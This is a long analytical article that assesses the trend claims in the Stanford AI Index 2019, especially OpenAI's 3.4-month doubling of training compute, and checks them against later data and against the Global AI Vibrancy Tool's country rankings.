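# The Stanford AI Index 2019 report and how its trend claims held up

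## What the 2019 AI Index was and how to read a trend claim in it

The AI Index is a yearly report that collects data on artificial intelligence, from research papers and test scores to investment, hiring and legislation. A committee based at Stanford University has issued it since 2017 for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. The third edition, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues' *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (2019), came out in December 2019. Its most repeated claim is that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The report also includes many other trends, which differ a good deal in their sources and in how far a reader can check them.

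Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute in California, coordinated the report. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, chaired the steering committee. The other members were John Etchemendy and Juan Carlos Niebles (Stanford), Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT), Barbara Grosz (Harvard), Jack Clark (OpenAI), Terah Lyons (Partnership on AI) and James Manyika (McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy). Saurabh Mishra of Stanford managed the project and edited the text.

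Among these employers, OpenAI also supplied the analysis of computing power, and McKinsey supplied the survey of AI adoption in companies. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), an account of a workshop that the AI Index held in October 2019, lists both as sponsors of the Index, along with Google, PwC, Genpact and AI21 Labs. The committee was therefore not independent of all of its sources, though this does not show that anyone distorted the data.

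### What was new in 2019

The project grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford programme for following the effects of AI over a century. The 2019 edition was the first from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), but the second under the HAI name. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) had already listed the Human-Centered AI Initiative as its publisher. Stanford had announced that Initiative only two months earlier, with the aim of creating an institute (Stanford HAI, *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative*, 2018). The institute followed, with Etchemendy as one of its two directors (Adams, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

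The AI Index clearly grew between 2017 and 2019. Shoham and colleagues conceded that the 2017 edition had leaned heavily towards North America, and in 2018 they added country-level detail, patents and new language tests. The 2019 edition had nine chapters. Three covered AI research output, conferences and technical performance, and the other six covered the economy, education, autonomous systems (vehicles and weapons), public perception, societal considerations such as ethics, and national government strategies. Perrault and colleagues wrote that it tracked three times as many data sets as the 2018 edition, though their introduction doesn't give either count. VentureBeat (2019) changed the comparison on the day of release, reporting three times more data sources than at the project's launch.

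Some of the new chapters contained kinds of data that the 2018 edition already had. The "public perception" chapter includes mentions of AI in the US Congress, in the British and Canadian parliaments and in companies' earnings calls (the conference calls in which managers discuss results with investors), all of which appeared in the 2018 edition. The chapter on national strategies had a forerunner in a 2018 overview of government initiatives in the United States, Europe and China. Of the new chapters, only those on autonomous systems and societal considerations have no counterpart in the 2018 table of contents.

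Even where a series carried over from an earlier edition, its unit could change. For earnings calls, Shoham and colleagues had plotted the number of AI mentions by companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The 2019 report gave the share of calls that mention AI, which rose from 0.01% in 2010 to 0.42% in 2018. Because the units differ, the two series can't be joined into one trend line.

The citation figures are even easier to misread. The 2018 edition reported that US authors on AI were cited 83% more than the world average, and the 2019 edition reported 40% more. Elsevier, the scientific publisher, supplied both figures, and both editions called the measure "field-weighted citation impact". But the 2018 edition describes a plain ratio of averages, while the 2019 edition describes a comparison with papers of the same year, subject area and document type. A real fall of that size in one year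 is hard to believe, and the change of method is the likelier explanation. A reader who combined the two editions into a trend would therefore report a large decline that probably didn't happen.

### Who counted

At launch, HAI reported more than 35 sponsoring partners and data contributors in *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report covers 3 times as many data sets*. Elsevier counted papers in Scopus, its database of peer-reviewed work. Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft's software built from the web, provided a separate count of papers, citations and patents. LinkedIn contributed data on hiring, and Bloomberg Government contributed data on US public spending. The consultancy PwC was also a partner. The Index drew on the commercial databases CAPIQ, Crunchbase and Quid for data on startup investment.

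Shoham told VentureBeat that the committee had set out "to be religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". However, Perrault and colleagues state in the technical appendix that Elsevier collected all of its data internally, and that the AI Index took no part in choosing the keywords or counting the papers. The committee could ask whether Elsevier's results looked reasonable, but could not recount the papers itself.

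Every figure based on Elsevier's set of AI papers depends on how the company identified them. It started with about 800 search terms, which it had graded as core, medium or low. It gave each matching record 5 points for a core term, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a low one, then divided the total by the length of the title and abstract. A classifier trained on about 1,500 publications used this score, Scopus subject codes and some other features to accept or reject each record.

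Microsoft defined AI differently from Elsevier. It classified computer vision, speech recognition and language processing as fields alongside AI, not within it, although users could write rules to include them. The two sources also assigned credit for papers differently. For a paper with two American authors, one Chinese and one British, Microsoft's method gives each of the three countries a third of a paper, while Elsevier's gives a whole paper to every region involved.

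In this report, which region publishes the most AI papers depends on the database. Using Scopus, Perrault and colleagues put China at 28% of the world's AI papers in 2018 and Europe at just over 27%, though they also called Europe the consistent leader. Using Microsoft's data, they put East Asia and the Pacific at 37% of AI journal papers and Europe and Central Asia at 24%. Some of the gap comes from the different regions and types of paper, so it doesn't cleanly measure the difference in method.

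HAI put the data behind the charts on a public drive, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. Redoing the counts is harder. Elsevier released the identifiers of its training papers and offers access to Scopus through developer keys, so a determined reader could reproduce part of the count. But Scopus adds older papers retroactively, so the same query run later can return a higher number for 1998 or 2018. For hiring, LinkedIn holds the underlying member profiles. In practice, checking a partner's figure mostly means finding a second source that measured something similar.

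### The arXiv Monitor

In one part of the 2019 edition, the Index tried to do some counting of its own. Matthew Kenney of Duke University built the AI Index arXiv Monitor, which searched the full text of papers on arXiv, the online repository where many AI researchers post work before peer review.

The program first selected papers by their arXiv category, which authors choose for themselves, then used keyword patterns to sort them by task and sub-task. To find papers on ethics and fairness, Kenney's system started from keywords suggested by word2vec, a method for finding words with similar uses. It then passed the text to BERT, a Google language model that the developers had trained to give a yes-or-no classification. For affiliations, another trained model picked out the names of institutions, and a lookup table matched universities to countries. The program identified companies by matching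 patterns against a list of prominent AI firms, so it presumably missed firms that weren't on the list.

The tool was meant to give an up-to-date picture of technical progress. This required comparing results, which was harder than sorting papers. According to Mishra and colleagues, Kenney and the builders of two similar tools explained at the October workshop that comparison is hard because papers come in varying formats, and teams use different data and training methods even when they report scores on the same test.

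The Monitor soon disappeared from the Index's listed tools. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), offered raw data and one interactive tool, for comparing countries. VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* (2021), published the same month, mentioned the arXiv monitor as something from previous years. *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (Sajadieh, Fattorini and colleagues, 2026) also lists one interactive tool. HAI's web page for the 2019 edition, *The 2019 AI Index Report* (2019), still refers to two tools but describes only the country comparison. Readers today therefore cannot rerun the Monitor's searches and have to rely on the appendix's description of the method.

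### Three kinds of claim

The highlights at the front of the report present very different kinds of claims in the same bullet format. Some are trends that the Index drew from partners' data, and others are trends it took whole from someone else's analysis. Elsewhere, the report also makes open forecasts. For any of these claims, it helps to ask who counted what, up to what date, and what later evidence would show that the trend had continued.

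The 2019 AI Index used partner data to measure the growth of AI research. In the highlights, Perrault and colleagues write that the volume of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018. In the chapter itself, they write that the *share* of AI papers among all papers grew three-fold, to 3% of journal publications and 9% of conference papers. Growth of 300% means four times as many papers, whereas a three-fold increase in share is growth of 200%. Both claims can be true, but if the number of AI papers had only quadrupled while their share tripled, the world's total output of papers would have risen by just a third in twenty years, which seems very low. This arithmetic cannot settle which figure the editors had in mind, but a plausible guess is that "three-fold" became "300%" in the highlights by mistake.

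Whether a trend claim refers to the number of AI papers or their share of all papers determines what would count as the trend continuing, since the number can keep rising while the share stays flat. The next edition doesn't settle whether the trend continued. In it, Stanford HAI reported that AI made up 3.8% of all peer-reviewed publications in 2019, but that figure combines journal and conference papers, which the 2019 edition counted separately.

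The Index took the 3.4-month doubling from an OpenAI analysis, which it credits in the chapter on technical performance but not in the highlights. Checking the trend means examining which AI systems OpenAI chose and how it estimated the computation behind each. Readers also need to check the date of the last system in the chart, because "has been doubling" in a December 2019 report sounds as if the trend held up to that month.

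An explicit forecast is easier to check than a trend claim because it has a deadline. The report includes one from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. The median forecaster gave a 90% chance that a single language model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, by May 2020. Whether or not that happened, one outcome is weak evidence about whether 90% was the right probability.

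A series of measured figures can also include forecasts. Perrault and colleagues give the 2019 attendance of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, as 13,500, up 41% on 2018, but that was the number the organisers expected. The report's 2019 figure for investment in AI startups, $37.4 billion, runs only to November 4, so it is not directly comparable with the $40.4 billion for 2018. At the same daily pace, the full-year total for 2019 would be about $44 billion. Growth from $1.3 billion in 2010 to that total would be 48% a year, which matches the average rate in the report's highlights ("over 48%"), while growth to the 2018 total would be 54% a year. The editors may therefore have used a full-year estimate for 2019, though the match could be a coincidence.

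The 2019 AI Index makes no forecast for most of its trends. If growth slowed after 2019, that is evidence against extrapolations of the trend, but not necessarily against the report's account of growth up to 2018.

### Doubling times and yearly growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, OpenAI and the AI Index used a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Perrault and colleagues round it to 10^20, which is about 16% too high, but this error is small compared with the growth in question. Despite the "per second" in its name, the unit measures an amount of work, so a machine half as fast can do the same petaflop/s-day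 of work in two days.

The report compares the growth of training compute with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison is loose because Moore's law concerns a single chip, while a developer can also raise training compute by buying more chips or running them for longer.

A doubling time is the time that a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If it is T months, the quantity after t months is 2^(t/T) times what it was at the start, and setting t to 12 gives the growth over a year:

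yearly growth factor = 2^(12/T)

For T = 3.4, the exponent is about 3.53 and the factor is about 11.5. Moore's law has a doubling time of two years, so T = 24, the exponent is 0.5 and the factor is about 1.4. Over five years, the first rate multiplies a quantity by roughly 205,000 and the second by less than 6.

The formula can also be rearranged to convert yearly growth into a doubling time. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, the 41% rise in NeurIPS attendance corresponds to a doubling time of about 24 months, which is the pace of Moore's law.

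Projections based on short doubling times are very sensitive to small errors. If the true figure had been 4 months instead of 3.4, compute would have grown 8-fold a year, and after five years it would have reached about 33,000 times its starting value, less than a sixth of what the shorter doubling time gives. The formula also assumes steady growth, but anyone can compute a doubling time from the first and last points of a series, even if the series jumped once and then stayed flat.

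## How to test the claim that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

In the report's highlights, Perrault and colleagues contrast the 3.4-month doubling time with a two-year doubling time before 2012. In the chapter on technical performance, they add that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given only a 7-fold increase. The numbers and much of the wording come from OpenAI.

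Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the original analysis, which OpenAI published on 16 May 2018 as *AI and compute*. OpenAI's site now has the text under the title of its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. A day after publication, the forecasting group AI Impacts quoted the original wording in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). The original gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and said that Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling time, would have given a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold. Going from 3.5 to 3.4 months only raises yearly growth from 10.8-fold to 11.5-fold, so the corrections affected the comparison with Moore's law more than the claim itself.

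In November 2019, a month before the Index came out, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark (of the Index's steering committee) and two other OpenAI staff extended the data back to 1959. They found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012, and the Index adopted their division into two eras. But the Index left out OpenAI's caveats that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from these data alone and that OpenAI was very uncertain about future compute use.

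### Counting AlexNet in two ways

OpenAI counted the operations directly when a paper described its system in enough detail. Otherwise, it estimated them by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the fraction of that speed it assumed the program had used, usually 33%.

Both methods work for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning. Its developers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. One image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Training also requires a backward pass to adjust the network, which brings the work to about three times that of a forward pass alone. So the direct count is:

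1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0056 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI gives 0.0054, presumably because it started from less rounded inputs. For the other method, the AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflops:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounds this to 0.0058. The two methods agree less well for some other systems. For Google's Neural Architecture Search, a program that designs networks by training thousands of candidates, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days with one method and 31 with the other. Its figure for Google's translation system is even less certain. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the published one, but went through it once instead of ten times, so it plausibly needed 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied its estimate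 for the published model by about 32, the geometric mean of that range. This gave 79 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 2.5 for the published model.

OpenAI aimed for its compute estimates to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3 for systems since 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones. These margins have little effect on the post-2012 trend. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. This is about 320,000 times AlexNet, or 18.3 doublings in just under 61 months, which is one every 3.3 months. If OpenAI's estimates were three times too high for AlphaGo Zero and three times too low for AlexNet, the doubling time would be 4.0 months, still six times faster than Moore's law.

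### Fifteen systems, none later than 2017

The choice of systems is a more serious problem. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI fitted its line to 15 systems, and that the 2019 addendum supplied only 10 more, all from before 2012. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail to estimate that compute.

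It isn't clear that all 15 meet the middle condition. The chart includes DQN, a 2013 system for playing Atari games, which by OpenAI's estimate used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet had a year earlier. But OpenAI left out the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind later language models, which had used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and listed it separately among important results that had needed little compute. Including a small system near the start of a series makes the fitted line steeper, as does leaving out small systems near the end. If the claim is about the largest training runs, OpenAI could fairly exclude small systems, but then DQN doesn't belong in the chart either.

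The newest system in the data is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, from December 2017, so the Index described the trend as current two years after its last data point. Doubling every 3.4 months gives about seven doublings in two years. Anyone checking the claim in December 2019 should therefore have looked for a training run roughly 130 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's.

No system from 2019 seems to have used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models, lists AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for playing StarCraft II, as the largest system of that year, with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Carey's figure implies 1.6 × 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero. Some of these estimates were made after the Index was published, but the record had probably stopped rising at the old pace before then.

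Some readers also took compute to mean performance. *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, from the Australian news site iTnews, described the 12-fold Moore's law comparison as an "increase in performance". Compute measures what developers put into training, and the same result can later take much less of it. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimated that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero's level of play with 8 times less compute, and reported that the Transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less. A 300,000-fold rise in compute therefore doesn't imply any particular gain in ability.

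### The argument over how long it could last

According to OpenAI, better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers using more chips at once and paying for them. Whether the trend could continue therefore depended largely on money. OpenAI thought it could continue for several more years. Startups were developing chips for AI, and researchers could combine several new ways of splitting up the work. The hardware used for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Companies used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they could move chips to training. OpenAI added that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

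This last argument is weaker than it looks, because at more than tenfold growth a year, spending would rise 200,000-fold, from $5 million to $1 trillion, in about five years. Cheaper chips would delay that, but not by much at that rate. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, nevertheless gave a more confident forecast than the one in the written analysis. Carey quotes him telling a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies.

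Carey set out the objection about cost in July 2018. At a 3.5-month doubling, compute rises tenfold in just under a year, while the price of a unit of compute takes 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a company willing to spend $20 billion would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of GDP would reach its limit in 5 to 6. Only a thousandfold drop in chip prices, on top of the usual decline, could extend this to about ten years. He presented all of these estimates as upper bounds. Carey's footnoted formula subtracts the price trend from the number of years per tenfold rise, when it should subtract it from the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this shortens the time limits by less than a tenth.

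Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's chart, which many people had read as a reason to expect very capable systems sooner, could also be a reason to expect a slowdown. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and they had also overestimated how long the growth could last. The argument doesn't show that a slowdown was coming, but it does show that predicting progress requires knowing how much the extra compute improves AI systems, as well as how fast compute is growing.

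In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated what the trend would cost at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If the trend continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. A single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. The GDP date would move only to November 2026 if the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

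Lohn and Musser concluded that the 3.4-month doubling would end within two to three years, if it hadn't already, and they were right. They also expected AI research to shift from ever-larger training runs to better algorithms and more specialised applications, but training runs kept growing.

### What later counts found

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, was an early test. Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov (2021) added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is less than one doubling in more than two and a half years. At the claimed rate, compute would have doubled about nine times.

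Lohn and Musser, however, wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. The disagreement seems to come from the height of the trendline, not its slope. Their line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, and GPT-3 used 3,640, which put it a little behind schedule. A line that starts from the previous record, AlphaGo Zero, and doubles every 3.4 months reaches about 1.1 million by the same date, roughly 300 times what GPT-3 used.

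Sevilla and colleagues re-examined the question with 123 notable systems and largely the same methods. For the period OpenAI had covered, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so OpenAI's figure described 2012 to 2017 reasonably well. For 2012 to early 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7.

They offer two explanations for the difference. One is that a single trend slowed, from doubling every four months or so before the end of 2017 to doubling every five months afterward. The other is that a few companies began far more expensive projects in late 2015, and OpenAI grouped these with ordinary systems. On this account, the compute used for ordinary systems grew at much the same rate before and after 2017, while the compute used for the expensive ones started far higher and doubled only about every ten months.

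Sevilla and colleagues prefer the account with the breakaway group, partly because a single trend had predicted developments after 2017 badly. Their estimated doubling times also give reason to doubt that a simple slowdown is the whole story. They estimate 3.7 and 4.5 months for the two halves of the period but 5.7 months for the whole, which is slower than either half. This can happen only if the fitted line drops between the halves, and in their results it drops by a factor of about 20. The later sample presumably includes many more small systems. However, the researchers first picked the breakaway group's members by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

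The estimated doubling time depends heavily on two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero comes near the end of OpenAI's chart and makes the line steeper, but in a series that runs to 2022, both programs come early in the large-scale period and make later growth look slower. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at record-setting systems from 2016 on, they found a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two programs and 7.5 without them, though their text gives the first figure as a year. The line also fitted much better without them. This suggests that DeepMind used an unusually large amount of compute for Go, and that AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to later growth.

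The estimate for AlphaGo Zero may be wrong. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times below the 2018 figure, without giving a reason in its table. With that figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. However, Google's translation system of September 2016 would then have used the most training compute in the period, and growth from AlexNet to that system is still a doubling every 3.5 months. The finding of rapid early growth therefore holds under the revision, but it depends on another uncertain estimate.

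More recent estimates of the doubling time are a little over five months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, which means it doubled every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, well below the 11.5 times that a 3.4-month doubling implies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a doubling time of 5.3 months for 47 leading models between 2010 and 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports growth of 5 times a year. Both draw on Epoch AI's work, so they are not independent confirmations.

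Spending still drives the growth, as Carey argued. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. The product is about 5.2, close to the annual growth in compute. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It expects lengthening them to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, which the largest models would reach in about 2027.

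### Extrapolating to 2025

The simplest test is to extend the trend and compare it with a later system. AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days is about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, and 300,000 times this is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which represents AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The largest system in Epoch AI's table is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The period from October 2017 to July 2025 is just under 93 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would give 27.3 doublings in that time, or growth by a factor of about 160 million. The table shows the same calculation with other doubling times, and with AlexNet as the starting point.

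| Doubling time | Projection from AlexNet (September 2012) | Projection from AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.9 × 10^31 FLOP, about 37,000 times too high | 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, about 48,000 times too high |
| 5.2 months | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter too low | 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 70 times too high |
| 2 years | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 12 million times too low | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 230 times too low |

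The 3.4-month trend predicts too much compute from either starting point. Even from Lohn and Musser's much lower trendline, it predicts more than 900 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But a 2019 forecast that growth would return to Moore's law would have been far too low.

Projecting a 5.2-month doubling time from AlexNet gives a close match, but this is less impressive than it looks because Epoch AI estimated that rate after the fact. The 70-fold overshoot from AlphaGo Zero is more useful because it shows that even a rate that describes the long run well gives a poor forecast if it starts from an unusually large system. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the record doubled about every eight months.

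In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Companies don't publish the compute behind every model, so there may have been a larger one. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a real pause in scaling up pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, as companies turned to training models to reason and to making their algorithms more efficient. The 3.4-month projection rises 11.5-fold every year. If there was no larger run by July 2026, the projection from AlphaGo Zero was by then more than 500,000 times too high.

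## How to compare countries with the report's tool and its data on national strategies

Perrault and colleagues offered the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website for comparing countries where users decide how much each measure counts. They wrote that a single ranking was tempting, but they chose this approach because comparisons between countries are "notoriously tricky". Five years later, three members of the 2019 committee helped write a paper that published a single ranking.

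### From raw counts to scores

The 2019 tool covers 28 countries and 34 indicators. An indicator is one measured series for a country, such as AI journal papers per head. Research and development has 21 indicators (papers, patents and their citations), the economy has 10 (skills, hiring, startup investment and industrial robots), and inclusion has 3, all about women in AI. The full list of definitions has 34 indicators, but the chapter's text gives inclusion 5, for a total of 36, and the appendix also mentions 36 variables.

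To be included, a country needed data on at least 24 of the 34 indicators, or about 70%. Each indicator needed data from half of the countries. The editors give this as 28 out of 123, which is 23%, so either the fraction or the count is wrong. They marked missing values "n/a" and left them out of the average rather than estimating them.

Since dollars and papers can't be added together, the tool converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

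score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The highest value gets 100 and the lowest gets 0, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean a country has none of what is being measured. One or two very high values also push the other countries' scores close to 0. For example, on total startup funding, the US scores 100 and China 77, while France, the next highest of the eight countries with their own pages in the report, scores 4.

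The US scores only 5 for patent citations, although North America accounted for over 60% of the world's AI patent citation activity in 2014–18, according to the report's highlights. Another country is unlikely to have had twenty times as many citations as the US. More likely, the maximum came from an earlier year, whose patents had had longer to collect citations. If so, a low citation score for 2018 partly reflects how recent the year was.

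Finally, users set the weights. One button weights all indicators equally, another keeps only absolute totals, and a third keeps only per-head figures. Users can also adjust each weight by hand. Equal weighting makes research 62% of the score, because 21 of the 34 indicators are about research.

### Three countries and two kinds of paper

The scores for AI conference papers and AI journal papers are enough to show how much the weights matter.

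| Country | Conference papers, total | Journal papers, total | Conference papers per head | Journal papers per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 80 | 33 | 40 |
| China | 80 | 100 | 6 | 12 |
| Singapore | 5 | 3 | 87 | 100 |

If only totals count, the US gets (100 + 80) / 2 = 90, China also gets 90, and Singapore gets 4. If only per-head figures count, Singapore leads with 93.5, followed by the US with 36.5 and China with 9. Weighting all four columns equally gives the US 63, China 50 and Singapore 49. Changing only the weights can therefore bring Singapore almost level with China, which publishes far more papers.

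### Did the tool dispel the idea of a two-country contest?

Perrault and colleagues wrote that the tool helps dispel the impression that AI is "largely a tussle between the US and China". They pointed to AI education in Finland, AI skills in India, government support in Singapore, and investment per head in Israel. No indicator in the tool measures government support, so the Singapore example must be based on other evidence.

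For a fuller test than these examples, the table below averages each country's scores from the country pages in four ways, leaving out missing values as the editors did. The first two rows use the 12 measures that the tool gives both as totals and per head.

| Weighting | United States | China | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 totals | 69 | 46 | 4 | 8 |
| The same 12 measures per head | 19 | 3 | 56 | 1 |
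| All 34 indicators equally | 50 | 32 | 32 | 22 |
| The three groups equally | 57 | 36 | 30 | 43 |

By totals, the US and China are far ahead of the other six countries, and Germany is third with 9. Per head, China ranks sixth. If the three groups of indicators count equally, India overtakes China, mainly because India scores 100 on two of the three inclusion indicators. China has no inclusion data, so its score of 36 is the average of the other two groups. Counting inclusion as zero would lower that score to 24 and put China behind Singapore.

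So the claim holds for how concentrated AI activity is within a country and for particular strengths such as skills, but not for overall scale, which is presumably what most people mean by a contest between the two countries. Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, still describes the race for AI dominance as often focused on the US and China, though she adds that other countries are key players.

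### A ranking after all

The 2024 version of the tool has 36 countries and 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars". *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) keeps the 0–100 scaling and the adjustable weights, but adds default weights and gives the resulting ranking for 2023. The US came first with 70.06, followed by China with 40.17 and the UK with 27.21. Per head, Luxembourg led with 46.84, ahead of Singapore (43.72) and the US (27.29).

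The weights came from four senior members of the AI Index team, whom the paper's abstract calls a "panel of experts". Each assigned weights separately, and the team took the median. Research got 29% of the total, the economy 23% and infrastructure 17%. The weights reflect both how much a subject matters and how good the data are. For instance, the four thought education relatively important but gave it 6% because its two indicators count only degree programmes taught in English. Three indicators with poor coverage got a weight of zero, so by default only 39 of the 42 affect the ranking.

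The team also reversed the 2019 rule on missing data. A country without a figure now gets the median of all countries for that year, which can overrate a country whose real figure is poor. Six countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, fell below the 70% data threshold, but the team kept them because of their strategic importance and advised users to treat their results with caution.

The default weight for having a national AI strategy is hard to defend. This yes-or-no indicator makes up 38.46% of the policy pillar, which makes up 11.43% of the total, so a "yes" is worth 4.4 points out of 100. The number of notable AI models a country produces is worth at most 3.7 points, and private investment in AI at most 3.6. In the 2023 ranking, France in sixth place was 4.4 points ahead of Singapore in tenth.

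*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, November 2025) extended the data to 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. According to AI Spectrum India, the number used for scoring fell from 42 to 23, grouped into seven pillars. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* reported scores of 78.6 for the US and 36.95 for China. India came third with 21.59, followed by South Korea with 17.24 and the UK with 16.64.

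Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 and the UK from sixth. But the 2024 release had ranked India fourth and the UK third for 2023, so the team must have recalculated that year with the new method. Compared with the ranking published in 2024, India rose one place rather than four, and the UK fell two places rather than rising one.

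No newer version had appeared by mid-November 2026, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) announced that an update would come by the end of the year. Until then, users should check which version a description refers to, because Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page still describes 42 indicators and data up to 2023.

### Is a single ranking worth having?

Fattorini and colleagues argue that governments need such measures to find out which policies work, and that companies need them to decide where to put resources. Forty-two separate charts would be hard to use for either purpose. Another argument for publishing default weights is that leaving the choice to users doesn't remove the problem. Many people will never move the sliders, and in 2019 the equal setting would have given them a score based mostly on research output. If the weights are published, critics can at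 least object to a specific one, such as the weight for national strategies.

A ranking suggests more precision than the scores can support. Only about nine points separate third place from tenth in the 2023 ranking, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in weights can move countries in the middle and lower tiers a long way. They also warn that one unusual value can shift a country's position for a year, and they plan to offer averages over three or five years.

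There is also no agreement on what a ranking should measure. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* compares nine projects, each covering between 19 and more than 170 countries. Some measure how much AI a country produces, others how ready it is to use AI or how responsibly it governs AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, includes fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. Such figures are available for many more countries than data on AI models, but they provide little information about AI itself.

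Even projects with similar aims can score the two leading countries differently. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China scores 46 countries on 41 indicators, including international cooperation. It gave the US 78.44 and China 60.49 for 2025, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The American score is almost the same as in Stanford's latest ranking, for 2024, but China's is more than 20 points higher. The Chinese institute also found that the gap had narrowed from 22 points in 2023 to 18 in 2025. Points on the two scales aren't equivalent, so this doesn't show which index is right, but it does mean that a claim like "China is half as strong as the US in AI" depends mostly on the choice of indicators.

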